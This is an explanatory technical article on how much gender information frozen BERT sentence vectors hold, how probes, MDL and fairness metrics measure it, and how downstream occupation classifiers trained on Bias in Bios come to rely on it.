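# Gender information in frozen BERT sentence representations and its effect on downstream classifiers

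## What is a frozen encoder, and what does it mean for it to leak gender?

A text encoder is a neural network that converts text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that software can use in place of the words. One of the most widely used is BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). An encoder is frozen when its weights stay as its original training left them while a separate, much smaller classifier learns a task from its vectors, such as sorting biographies by occupation. If the vectors also record whether a text describes a woman or a man, the classifier can use gender even without gender labels. Gender leakage is how much better than guessing someone can predict gender from the vectors.

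BERT is old by the standards of the field, but people still use it heavily. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports that BERT-base, the standard size, had 90 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025. A review, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), still recommends encoders for tasks where the input has a bounded length and the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score.

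### How BERT turns a text into a vector

BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second passage of the input. In BERT-base, each token's vector has 768 numbers, and twelve layers revise it in turn. Within each layer, self-attention adds to a token's vector a weighted share of the vectors at all other positions, on both sides. By the last layer, the vector for "surgery" in a sentence that begins with "She" can therefore contain information about the pronoun.

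BERT places an artificial token, [CLS] (short for "classification"), in front of every text. Its starting vector is always the same, so any difference between its final vectors for two biographies must come from the other tokens through self-attention. Devlin and colleagues intended this final vector, called the [CLS] vector, as a summary of the whole input for classification. The usual alternative is mean pooling, which averages the final vectors of all the tokens.

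BERT's weights come from pretraining on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks that need no human labels. In the first, the network predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from their context. The training program replaces 80% of these tokens with a [MASK] token and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. In the second task, next-sentence prediction, the network receives two passages. The second passage follows the first in half of the examples and comes from elsewhere in the corpus in the rest. A small classifier uses the [CLS] vector to predict whether the second passage follows the first.

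Neither pretraining task uses gender labels, but both encourage the network to encode gender. Predicting a masked "she" or "his" is easier when the surrounding vectors carry information about the person described. Next-sentence prediction plausibly has the same effect, since a passage about "her" is more likely to follow one about a woman. The [CLS] vector then draws on token vectors that already contain this information.

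The [CLS] vector may not be a good summary for other purposes. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training, because it was trained with next-sentence prediction. RoBERTa, a 2019 retraining of the same architecture, dropped next-sentence prediction, so its first-token vector has no direct training signal of its own.

### Frozen use and fine-tuning

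The standard way to apply BERT is to fine-tune it, which means adding a classification layer on top of the [CLS] vector and continuing to train all 110 million weights on the new task. When BERT is frozen, its weights stay fixed and only the added classifier is trained.

Freezing an encoder can reduce accuracy slightly or substantially. On a task of tagging names in text, Devlin and colleagues reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.1 with frozen features from the last four layers and 96.4 with fine-tuning, though they placed a sizeable recurrent network on top of the frozen features. Simple classifiers on whole-text vectors do much worse. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) trained a modern version of BERT with 239 million weights. It averaged 86.4 on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding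 tests, after fine-tuning, but 67.4 when they froze it and fitted a linear classifier to mean-pooled vectors. They conjecture that the last layers specialise in reconstructing missing tokens, and vectors from three layers earlier did score somewhat higher, at 70.2. In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) found that whether freezing or fine-tuning works better depends on how closely the new task resembles the pretraining.

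People freeze encoders mostly for practical reasons. Running the encoder takes most of the computation, and a frozen encoder has to process each text only once. The 768-number vectors of 400,000 biographies take up about 1.2 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and an organisation that stores them can train separate classifiers for occupation, seniority and location without running BERT again. Some users cannot retrain the encoder because they lack the computing power or access to the model's internal weights, as Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) note in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. Freezing also helps researchers identify the source of bias. In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only small networks on its vectors, so that they could attribute the bias they measured to BERT rather than to the training for the task.

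The pipeline in all such work has the same shape:

text → frozen encoder → vector x → downstream head → decision

The downstream head is the small classifier. In its simplest form, it computes a score for every possible label y, s(y) = w(y)·x + b(y), and outputs the label with the highest score. With 28 occupations and a 768-number vector x, the head has 21,532 trainable weights. Gender, written Z, is the protected attribute, which means the decision is not supposed to depend on it. Z is never an input to the head, so any influence it has on the decision must pass through x.

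### The Bias in Bios dataset

Most measurements of this pipeline use the biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected for *Bias in Bios*. They searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 English biographies with a median length of 72 tokens. The occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The opening sentence supplies the occupation label, and the classifier receives only the rest. In a hypothetical biography of Nancy Lee, "a registered nurse", the classifier has to predict *nurse* from sentences about her degree and her experience in patient support.

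Later studies use slightly fewer texts. *Null It Out* (2020) used 393,423 biographies because 5,557 were no longer online. Hugging Face hosts a public copy of this reduced version, LabHC's *Bias in Bios*. The usual split is 65% for training, 10% for development and 25% for testing.

The gender label comes from pronouns. Biographies of this kind are normally in the third person and usually written by the subject or someone who knows the subject, so De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the pronoun as likely self-identification, though they cannot confirm who wrote any given text. The label has two values, so a person who goes by "they" has no correct label. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither value. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) adds that gender should in general come from the individual's own report, since inferring it can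 be inaccurate and reductive. People with online biographies also differ from the workforce at large.

Pronouns determine each biography's gender label, and they remain in the text unless someone deletes them. Predicting gender from a full biography can therefore amount to detecting which pronoun it contains.

### Probes, chance level and leakage

Researchers test whether a vector contains some piece of information by training a probe, a classifier that predicts that information from the vector. As *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes, they generate a trained model's vectors for a labelled dataset, train the probe to predict the labels from those vectors, and report how well it performs. A gender probe predicts Z from x and plays no part in the occupation decision.

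A probe's accuracy should be compared with chance, which is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. For gender in the usual Bias in Bios split, chance is about 53.5%. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) define a protected attribute as leaked if a classifier trained on the vectors can predict it with accuracy above chance, and as guarded if no such classifier can be trained. By that standard, the frozen [CLS] vector leaks gender almost completely, since Saillenfest and Lemberger recovered gender from it with 99.4% accuracy.

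"No such classifier" is a strong condition, and in practice the result depends on which classifiers someone tries. A linear probe, which can only weigh and add the 768 numbers, measures whether the information is linearly decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) emphasises that this is a narrower property than being present at all. Linear guardedness is the corresponding weaker guarantee that no linear classifier beats a constant guess, though a nonlinear one still might. More flexible probes can memorise their training examples. Belinkov describes a check for this in which the experimenter assigns labels at random and measures how well the probe learns them. Nonlinear probes tend to do well on these random labels, so part of their accuracy on real ones may come from the probe and not from the vector.

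Occupation also complicates the measurement, because nurses in the data are mostly women and a probe could beat 53.5% just by detecting nursing vocabulary. Elazar and Goldberg avoided the equivalent problem in their data, which consisted of tweets labeled for race, gender and age, by training and testing the probe on samples balanced between the groups. Another remedy is to probe within a single occupation. This measures conditional leakage, the gender information that remains among people with the same task label. *Null It Out* points out that gender may be predictable among the nurses even when it is unpredictable across the whole dataset.

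### Information in the vector and information in the decision

A vector can leak gender without the decision depending on gender. Suppose x had only two numbers, the first measuring surgical vocabulary and the second equal to +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. A probe would recover gender perfectly from x, regardless of how the classifier's head used it. A head that scores "surgeon" with weights (1, 0) would make the same decisions if the second number were missing, while a head with weights (1, −0.3) lowers every woman's score by 0.3 and raises every man's by the same amount.

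The head cannot use gender information if none can be recovered from x, but it may also leave recoverable information unused. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of probing. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that high probe accuracy did not reliably mean that a model used the information for its main task. It proposes removing the information from the vector and checking whether the predictions change. One can also push the vector along a suspected gender direction and observe the output, a causal test that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They caution that one push may shift several features at once, so a changed output shows influence without explaining the mechanism.

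A classifier can use gender without producing unequal results. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a classifier put weight on the word "women" even in occupations that it identified about equally well for men and women. Unequal results therefore have to be measured separately from the use of gender.

### Fairness metrics

The most common measure starts from the true positive rate (TPR), the share of an occupation's actual members whom the classifier recognises. For gender z and occupation y, with Ŷ the predicted and Y the true occupation:

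TPR(z, y) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = z, Y = y)

The TPR gap for an occupation is the women's rate minus the men's. Take 200 surgeons, half of them women:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual surgeons | 100 | 100 |
| Recognised as surgeons | 60 | 80 |
| Missed | 40 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The gap is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. If a recruiter used the classifier to find surgeons in a pool that was half women, the list of 140 names would be 43% women. A gap of zero in every occupation corresponds to the fairness criterion called equality of opportunity.

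Because these counts are so small, the gap in the table has a standard error of about 0.06 and is compatible with a true gap anywhere between roughly −0.07 and −0.33. Gaps for the rarer occupations in Bias in Bios are also uncertain. For example, the test portion contains only about 350 rappers, women and men combined.

Romanov and colleagues combine the 28 gaps into one number, the root mean square (RMS), by squaring each gap, averaging the squares over the occupations, and taking the square root.

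RMS gap = √( (1/28) · Σ gap(y)² )

They chose the root mean square (RMS) over a plain average because it gives larger gaps more weight and stops opposite gaps from cancelling. With gaps of −0.20 for surgeons and +0.20 for nurses, the plain average is zero and the RMS is 0.20. However, the RMS doesn't show which gender is at a disadvantage or in which occupations, and it weights all occupations equally, so rappers count as much as professors. Sampling noise also pushes it upwards, because squaring makes every random deviation positive. Even a classifier with no real gaps would therefore score above zero on a finite test set.

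Demographic parity ignores the true occupation and compares how often women and men receive each prediction. Saillenfest and Lemberger report it as a sum over occupations:

DP = Σ | P(Ŷ = y | Z = woman) − P(Ŷ = y | Z = man) |

A value of zero means that the classifier's predictions have the same distribution in both groups. The measure is included because the TPR gap can be unreliable when occupation and gender are strongly correlated.

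The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose the surgeons in the table belong to a larger set of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the classifier also mislabels 30 other women and 20 other men as surgeons. It then predicts "surgeon" for 9% of the women and 10% of the men, which adds only 0.01 to the demographic parity sum, but the TPR gap is still −0.20. Conversely, a classifier that made no errors on Bias in Bios would have TPR gaps of zero but would violate demographic parity, because the mix of jobs differs between the women and men in the dataset.

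## How much gender information does the frozen [CLS] vector hold?

When the pronouns stay in the text, the gender of the person described can be predicted almost without error from the frozen [CLS] vector of BERT-base. Saillenfest and Lemberger ran the Bias in Bios biographies through the model, kept only the 768 numbers at [CLS], and trained a small neural network to predict gender from them. Averaged over five runs, the network was right for 99.4% of the test biographies. That is roughly 600 mistakes on about 99,000 texts, compared with about 46,000 from always guessing "man".

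The same type of network predicted occupation from the same vectors with 80.0% accuracy. The tasks differ in difficulty because there are 28 occupations and only two gender labels. Still, gender is evidently one of the easier things to predict from these vectors, which people use to predict jobs.

### Were the pronouns still in the text?

The 99.4% almost certainly comes from biographies that still contained "he" and "she". Saillenfest and Lemberger used the version of the dataset prepared for *Null It Out*, and they describe no step that deletes pronouns in their account of the data and encoding. The public copy of that version, which contains biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, still has the pronouns. One text begins "He is also the project lead" and another "She is able to assess". It also has first names such as Brittni. The text field in *bias in bios verified software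 devs only*, a subset limited to software developers, contains the same kinds of pronouns and names.

Since the gender labels come from those same pronouns, the result mainly shows that the [CLS] vector preserves an explicit cue with hardly any loss. It provides little evidence of how well the vector records subtler cues, such as a women's college or a typically female specialism, which are all that remain once the gender words are deleted.

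### Which layers carry it

Bhardwaj and colleagues made an early attempt to trace gender through BERT layer by layer. They gave BERT one word at a time, such as "actress" or "baron", and trained a separate probe on the output of each of the twelve layers, once using the [CLS] vector and once using the average of all token vectors. In both settings, the probes outperformed a baseline network that learned gender from word pieces without using BERT. The [CLS] vector therefore holds detectable gender information even when the input is a single gendered word.

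Bhardwaj and colleagues also looked for the direction in which each layer represents gender. They wrote two passages that differed only in eleven pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", and subtracted the vectors at matching positions. They took the main direction of these differences as the layer's gender direction. The direction at the input, before any attention, had high cosine similarity with the directions in later layers, meaning that they pointed in similar directions. They concluded that the later layers mostly pass on gender information that the word vectors already contain. That fits BERT's design, in which each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it.

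The upper layers may still matter more for what ends up in the output. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) summarises a 2020 study in which Liang and colleagues tried removing gender from different parts of BERT. Changing layers 7 to 10 had the largest effect, while changing a single attention head (one of the parallel attention units within a layer) had little effect.

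Another result from Bhardwaj and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained probes to sort words into female, male and neutral. When the probes wrongly gave a neutral word a gender, they chose "male" 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the layer, whereas the baseline network split these errors almost evenly. Bhardwaj and colleagues took this as evidence that BERT attaches gender even to neutral words such as "guest" or "owner". But many female words in English have an ending such as "-ess", so a probe could have learned to treat any word without a female marker as male. The training set also had only 222 words per category.

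### How it spreads across the vector

Klein and colleagues trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words, and saved copies as training progressed. From each copy they took the final-layer vectors of gendered nouns such as *moeder* (mother) and *koning* (king), then trained a linear classifier to tell female words from male ones. They put all occurrences of a word in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not score well by memorising particular words.

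Accuracy was about 50% at the start of training. It passed 68% by the end of the second epoch (one epoch is a full pass through the training text) and levelled off just above 92% after about 20 epochs. The model's error at predicting masked words also fell sharply between epochs 16 and 20. The timing suggests that gender becomes linearly separable as the model gets better at its pretraining task, though one training run can't show that one causes the other.

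A classifier using only the most informative of the vector's 768 numbers, number 211, was more than 77% accurate, but one using the other 767 was still more than 92% accurate, so no single number was decisive. Klein and colleagues also found that many individual numbers could be used to identify male words well, but fewer could for female words, and they suggest that the model treats male as the default. Part of this asymmetry may come from the method, because a classifier with only one weakly informative number tends to assign most words to the same class, which raises that class's score and lowers the other's.

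Gender can be spread over many of the vector's numbers and still occupy only one direction. If gender shifted 100 of the 768 numbers by the same small amount, no single number would be decisive, but one weighted sum would recover gender, and removing that one direction would delete it. *Null It Out* tested directions in GloVe, an older type of embedding with one fixed vector per word, and found that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. Gender also occupies more than one direction in BERT's [CLS] vector, since Saillenfest and Lemberger's nonlinear probe still reached 98.6% after they removed the direction that carries the linear signal.

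### When a stereotype outweighs "she"

A vector can contain both the gender a text states and the gender usually associated with an occupation. To see which is stronger, Klein and colleagues put job titles into 5,148 short sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"). They checked whether the job title's final-layer vector fell on the female or the male side of the gender direction from the earlier experiment. They counted a job as stereotypically female if women made up more than half of its workers in Dutch labour statistics for 2024.

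The job title's vector matched the gender of the subject in 82.5% of the sentences that fitted the stereotype and in 43.7% of those that went against it. Dutch job titles can carry a female ending, as in *verpleegster* for a female nurse, and this made a large difference:

| Subject and form of the job title | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Man, unmarked title | 93% | 40% |
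| Woman, unmarked title | 60% | 9% |
| Woman, title with a female ending | 97% | 83% |

When the job title was not marked for gender, the gender of the sentence's subject had almost no influence on the vector. In male-dominated jobs, the vector fell on the male side for 93% of the sentences about men and 91% of those about women. In female-dominated jobs, it fell on the male side for 40% of both. The vector for *loodgieter* (plumber) reflected the usual gender of plumbers even when the sentence began with "she".

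The two experiments measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 99.4%. Klein and colleagues looked at the vector of the job title alone, along a direction derived from other nouns. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a probe on the [CLS] vectors of biographies, which can draw directly on the pronouns that most biographies repeat several times. The Dutch model was also trained on less than 1% as much text as the original BERT, and Klein and colleagues caution that their single direction mixes grammatical endings with stereotypes. Their study still gives a reason to expect that the vectors for a female surgeon's biography contain conflicting gender information from "she" and "surgeon". A probe trained on pronoun labels would measure only how well it can recover the gender indicated by "she".

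### Mean pooling and newer models

Gender appears to be slightly easier to recover from mean-pooled vectors than from [CLS] vectors. *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2025) tested how well simple methods could locate attributes such as gender, race and religion in the vectors of frozen encoders, text-generating decoder models and an OpenAI embedding model. For the open models, it tested both kinds of pooling. Mean-pooled vectors gave higher correlations with the true labels than [CLS] vectors, and encoders did better than decoders. OpenAI's embedding model did best overall, which Schröder and colleagues attribute partly to its vectors being 1.5 to 2 times as long.

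The advantage of mean pooling is plausible, because an average includes the pronouns' own vectors, while [CLS] receives information from them only through attention. It can hardly matter for full biographies, where a nonlinear probe gets 99.4% from [CLS], leaving at most 0.6 points to gain. The ranking also combines results from several attributes and datasets, so it is not a precise estimate for gender in BERT.

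A linear classifier that Schröder and colleagues trained and tested on Bias in Bios reached an average F1 score of 0.91 for gender. When they trained it on a different dataset and tested it on the biographies, the score fell to 0.45. The other datasets contained online comments and stereotyped sentences, whose labels record which groups a text mentions, sometimes several at once. Some of the drop therefore reflects a change in what the "gender" label means. Even so, a probe that does well on biographies may detect the pattern that "he" and "she" leave in short professional profiles rather than a general representation of gender.

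Newer encoders also capture the speaker's gender, even when the text is about something else. Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024), in *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, collected transcripts from 168 YouTubers and averaged the token vectors of frozen RoBERTa and DeBERTa models, both successors of BERT. Their best probes separated cisgender men from cisgender women with an F1 score of 0.81. With five groups, including transgender and non-binary speakers, almost all models scored above 0.5, compared with 0.2 for random guessing. Larger models tended to score higher.

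With so few speakers, a probe might identify individuals by their catchphrases or favourite topics instead of detecting gender. Knupleš and colleagues therefore masked the words that were unusually typical of each speaker, about 14% of all tokens. Scores in the five-way task fell by only about 0.05. This makes it less likely that the probe relied on identifying speakers, but doesn't rule it out, because masking words doesn't remove a person's sentence structure or general style.

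*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compared vectors without training a classifier, using six multilingual embedding models of the kind recruiters use to match candidates with jobs. For each occupation in Bias in Bios, Yadav calculated the average cosine similarity between the women's biographies and the men's, and interpreted a higher value as less bias. The average over the 28 occupations was 0.776 for E5-Base, a widely used embedding model, and 0.383 for LaBSE, an older one.

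The cosine similarity between women's and men's vectors doesn't show that LaBSE leaks more gender than E5. The score depends on how similar a model's vectors are in general, and it doesn't compare the similarity between women and men with the similarity among women or among men. If every woman's vector were (10, 1) and every man's were (10, −1), the similarity between the groups would be 0.98, but a probe could predict gender perfectly from the second number. If all vectors pointed in random directions, the similarity would be close to zero, and no probe could beat chance.

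For this reason, Yadav warns against comparing model families and instead compares each model with its own fine-tuned versions, but these comparisons are also fragile. Training E5-Base to imitate its own original outputs lowered its score to 0.599, which looked like a large increase in bias. When Yadav centred the vectors on their mean or removed their dominant directions, the difference became unstable and sometimes changed sign.

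### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

A flexible enough probing classifier can learn almost any labelling of its training data, whatever the vectors contain. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, describe how this has divided researchers. Some insist on simple probes, while others argue that simple probes miss too much. A common safeguard is the control task, in which the experimenter assigns labels at random and checks that the probe fails to learn them. In its original form, every occurrence of a word gets the same random label, so a probe that memorises each word's label can succeed even on new sentences. If it does, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about what the vectors contain.

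Memorisation is not a convincing explanation for the 99.4% result. Each biography is a different text, so memorising random labels in the training set would not help on the test set. The number of training examples also matters. A linear probe on 768 numbers can generally fit any labelling of up to 769 texts. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their two-way probes on 444 words, which is below that limit, but the public training set of Bias in Bios has about 257,000 biographies, which is far above it.

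Levy and colleagues object that control tasks add another mechanism to an already complicated procedure and make it harder to tell where a result comes from. The objection is fair for subtle properties such as grammatical structure, where the probe itself may learn much of the task, but a probe has to learn far less to detect the trace of a pronoun.

### Minimum description length

Accuracy also doesn't show how easily the probe learned to predict gender. A probe can reach 99% on two sets of vectors but need a hundred training examples for one and a hundred thousand for the other. Minimum description length (MDL) accounts for this by measuring how many bits it would take to send all the gender labels to someone who already has the vectors. Knupleš et al. and Saillenfest and Lemberger both report MDL alongside accuracy.

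In the usual procedure, called online coding, the sender divides the data into blocks. The labels of the first block cost one bit each, because no probe exists yet. The sender and the receiver then train identical probes on that block and use the predictions to encode the second one. They retrain on both blocks before encoding the third, and so on. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

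MDL = n₁ + Σ −log₂ p(z | x)

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block and the sum runs over all later biographies. A confident, correct prediction costs almost nothing. A prediction of 50% costs one bit, and giving the true label a probability of 1% costs 6.6. Low totals mean that the probe learned quickly and made few confident mistakes.

Saillenfest and Lemberger found that sending the gender labels for 100,000 biographies takes 2.7 kilobits when the [CLS] vectors are available. Without the vectors, sending the same labels would take about 99.6 kilobits, given that 53.5% belong to the larger group. The vectors therefore shorten the message by about 97%, to an average of 0.027 bits per person, which means gender is very easy to extract from them.

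MDL can reveal changes that accuracy barely shows. When Saillenfest and Lemberger removed the linear gender signal, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.6%, but MDL rose almost sixfold, to 15.7 kilobits. Similarly, when Knupleš and colleagues compared encoders, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large tied on F1, but MDL showed that gender was slightly easier to extract from DeBERTa.

High values of this measure do not translate neatly into an amount of remaining gender information. Some of the vectors from which Saillenfest and Lemberger had erased most gender information scored above 190 kilobits, about twice the number of bits needed to send the labels without any vectors. The probe probably overfits, finding false patterns that lead it to make confident errors, each of which adds several bits to the score.

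Levy and colleagues raise a more basic objection: MDL measures how easily a probe extracts a property but doesn't settle which probe to use. For a frozen encoder, though, ease of extraction is close to what matters. The downstream head is itself a small classifier with limited training data, so information that is very hard to extract is unlikely to affect its decisions. Neither MDL nor accuracy shows whether a head trained on occupations uses gender.

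### Indicator tasks

Levy and colleagues instead propose doing without the trained classifier. Their indicator tasks test for a property directly from the distances between vectors. One of them, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), measures whether one group of words lies closer to career terms and another closer to family terms. Another checks whether words with a male or female bias have words with the same bias among their 100 nearest neighbours.

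They tried this on BERT's word vectors, leaving out explicitly gendered words and every sentence that contained one. A linear probe could separate male-biased from female-biased words with 99.95% accuracy. After they applied a method that erases linear gender information, the probe's accuracy fell to 48.7%, which suggests complete success, but the indicators hardly changed. The WEAT score fell from 1.17 to 1.13 (anything above 0.8 counts as large), and the correlation between a word's bias and that of its neighbours fell from 0.638 to 0.601.

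The experiment is good evidence that a linear probe's failure does not prove that gender information is absent, but it is weaker evidence against probing in general. Levy and colleagues had labelled the words by their position along a linear gender direction, so a linear probe was bound to do almost perfectly before that direction was removed and badly afterwards. A nonlinear probe like the one Saillenfest and Lemberger used can detect some of what a linear probe misses. Levy and colleagues reply that such a probe is harder to interpret, because more of its success may come from the probe itself rather than the representation.

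Bias indicators such as WEAT can also miss bias. When Levy and colleagues replaced the career and family terms with terms for art and science, they detected no bias with WEAT, even in the original vectors. The result depends on which words the experimenter chooses, and WEAT measures stereotypes attached to words, not the gender of a particular person in a biography.

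## How does a classifier that never sees gender come to use it?

A downstream head learns to use gender because gender helps it predict the labels in its training data. During training, the head receives a vector and an occupation for each biography, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. If most surgeons in the data are men, whatever distinguishes men's vectors from women's also helps distinguish surgeons from everyone else. The algorithm gives weight to that difference, as it does to surgical vocabulary, because both reduce the head's errors.

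### The first training step

For a linear head, the effect appears in the very first step of training. Suppose that every vector has the form

x = Z·d + u

where Z is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, d is the direction in which the encoder represents gender, and u is the rest of the vector, which this simplified model treats as independent of Z.

The head converts its scores into a probability p(y | x) for each occupation. Training lowers the average of −log p(y | x) for the true occupation, and gradient descent does so by moving the weights for occupation y a small distance along

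E[ (1[Y = y] − p(y | x)) · x ]

Here 1[Y = y] equals 1 for people in that occupation and 0 for everyone else, and E is the average over the training data. If all weights start at zero, the head gives everyone the same probabilities. When the intercepts b(y) already match the occupations' shares of the data, the average is exactly a covariance:

Cov(1[Y = y], x) = Cov(1[Y = y], Z)·d + Cov(1[Y = y], u)

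The same holds for any starting intercepts if the vectors have a mean of zero. The weights for "surgeon" therefore move along the gender direction d by an amount that depends on the covariance between being a surgeon and being a woman. With q for the occupation's share of the biographies, that covariance is

Cov(1[Y = y], Z) = 2·q·(1 − q)·(share of women in y − share of women elsewhere)

The covariance between gender and the occupation label is zero only if women are as common in the occupation as outside it. It is negative for surgeons, so the first training step lowers women's scores for "surgeon", and it is positive for nurses. The covariance comes from the task data and the direction d comes from the encoder, so the classifier can use gender without ever receiving Z as an input.

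*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that a linear classifier can improve on a constant guess whenever the average vector differs between classes, or equivalently, whenever the labels and the vector have a nonzero covariance. If gender were the only information in u that helped predict occupation, the head would still learn to use it.

In real biographies, u is not independent of gender. For example, u includes nursing vocabulary, and most nurses are women. The formula still holds because it depends only on the linearity of covariance. However, the part of the weights that comes from u also separates women from men to some extent.

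Later steps can strengthen or undo the first one. For a linear predictor that least squares has fitted completely, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give the final weights as

w = Var(x)⁻¹ · Cov(x, Y)

The same covariance appears, but it is multiplied by the inverse of the variance, which discounts whatever the parts of the vector have in common. Gender keeps its weight only to the extent that it improves on predictions made from the rest of the vector. If the text were always enough to determine the occupation, a fully trained head would give gender no weight.

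A classifier trained on limited data may put too much weight on the gender information in BERT's representations. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) reports that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent tend to overestimate moderately predictive features when examples are scarce. The finding concerns such features in general, but gender is plausibly one of them for the rarer occupations in Bias in Bios.

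### A worked example

Take 1,000 people whose biographies, apart from gender, fit a surgeon and a non-surgeon equally well. Half of them are surgeons. Men make up 80% of the surgeons and 40% of the others:

| | Surgeons | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 |
| Women | 100 | 300 |

A well-trained head that can recover gender perfectly from x gives each man a probability of 400/600 = 0.67 of being a surgeon and each woman 100/400 = 0.25. In log-odds, the scale on which a linear head adds up evidence, these are 0.69 and −1.10, a gap of 1.79. For the head to rate a woman as highly as a man, the rest of her biography has to favour "surgeon" six times as strongly as his.

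Now suppose that the head can tell men from women with only 77% accuracy. It can no longer separate the four groups in the table, only people whose vectors look male from people whose vectors look female:

| | Vector looks male | Vector looks female | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender recoverable with 100% accuracy | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1.79 |
| Gender recoverable with 77% accuracy | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

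The log-odds gap halves. The difference in average predicted probability between men and women shrinks more, from 0.42 to 0.12, because the head now places 23% of each gender on the wrong side. Decisions can still be very unequal. The probabilities 0.60 and 0.38 lie on either side of 0.5, so a head that outputs the more likely label would correctly identify 77% of the male surgeons in this group and 23% of the female ones.

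Gender matters this much only because the rest of the text is neutral. If the rest of the text favoured "surgeon" with log-odds of 3, the head would score the man 0.98 and the woman 0.87, and classify both as surgeons.

The calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that gender is unrelated to the rest of the text among surgeons and, separately, among other people. Otherwise the shares of 80% and 40% would not apply to people with neutral biographies. For instance, if female surgeons mentioned teaching more often than male surgeons, the surgeons with neutral biographies would include more women. The 77% case also assumes that the head misidentifies gender equally often for men and women and in both occupational groups.

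### Reversing the link between gender and occupation

A head that relies on gender should fail when the usual link between gender and occupation is reversed. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, using a linear head on a frozen DistilBERT encoder (a smaller version of BERT) with mean pooling. They built ten two-way tasks from Bias in Bios, each pairing a mostly male occupation with a mostly female one, such as attorney and paralegal. The head never received gender labels, but names and pronouns stayed in the text.

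In one half of the training data, 99% of the people had the gender typical of their occupation, and in the other half 80% did. Nobody in the test data did, so every attorney was a woman and every paralegal was a man. Each wrong answer was therefore the occupation typical of the person's gender.

The head classified 43.35% of the test biographies correctly, averaged over the ten pairs, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy was only 8.4% for attorney and paralegal. The five pairs with the most similar average vectors had a mean accuracy of 28.3%, compared with 58.4% for the five least similar pairs. This fits the surgeon example, in which gender matters most when the rest of the text does not determine the occupation. But similarity does not explain all of the results, since DJ and nurse were among the least similar pairs and accuracy there was only 47.1%.

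Grunenwald and colleagues then retrained the same head on the same frozen vectors with a method called invariant risk minimisation. It penalises weights that suit one part of the training data better than another. This discourages reliance on gender, because gender was more strongly linked to occupation in one half of the data than in the other. Accuracy on the reversed data rose to 78.78%, so the vectors already contained enough occupational information, but the head had relied more on gender after ordinary training. For attorney and paralegal, though, accuracy reached only 47.1%.

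These numbers don't measure how strongly an ordinary occupation classifier depends on gender. The artificial link between gender and occupation in the training data was stronger than the natural one for many of these occupations, and Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately gave 25% of the training biographies the wrong occupation to make vocabulary less reliable relative to gender. In a supplementary task with six occupations, which they ran only once, accuracy fell from 89.7% on data with the same gender link as the training data to 70.6% on data with the link reversed, and only about a quarter of the predictions followed the reversed gender cue.

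### What happens with the natural imbalance

*Bias in Bios* measured the effect without altering the mix of men and women. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of occupation classifier on the biographies, none of which used BERT:

- a logistic regression on a list of which words occur in the text
- a logistic regression on the average of the words' fastText vectors, an older type of pretrained word vector
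- a recurrent neural network that processes the fastText vectors in order and takes a weighted average of the results, with larger "attention" weights on the words that matter more for the prediction

Each classifier was trained twice, once on the original text and once on scrubbed text, which omitted the person's first name and eleven words, including "she", "his" and "Mr".

With the full text, the classifier favoured women more in recognising members of occupations with a larger share of women. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women was 0.85 for the word lists, 0.86 for the averaged vectors and 0.82 for the recurrent network. The covariance formula predicts this pattern, because the push along the gender direction depends on how far an occupation's share of women differs from the share elsewhere.

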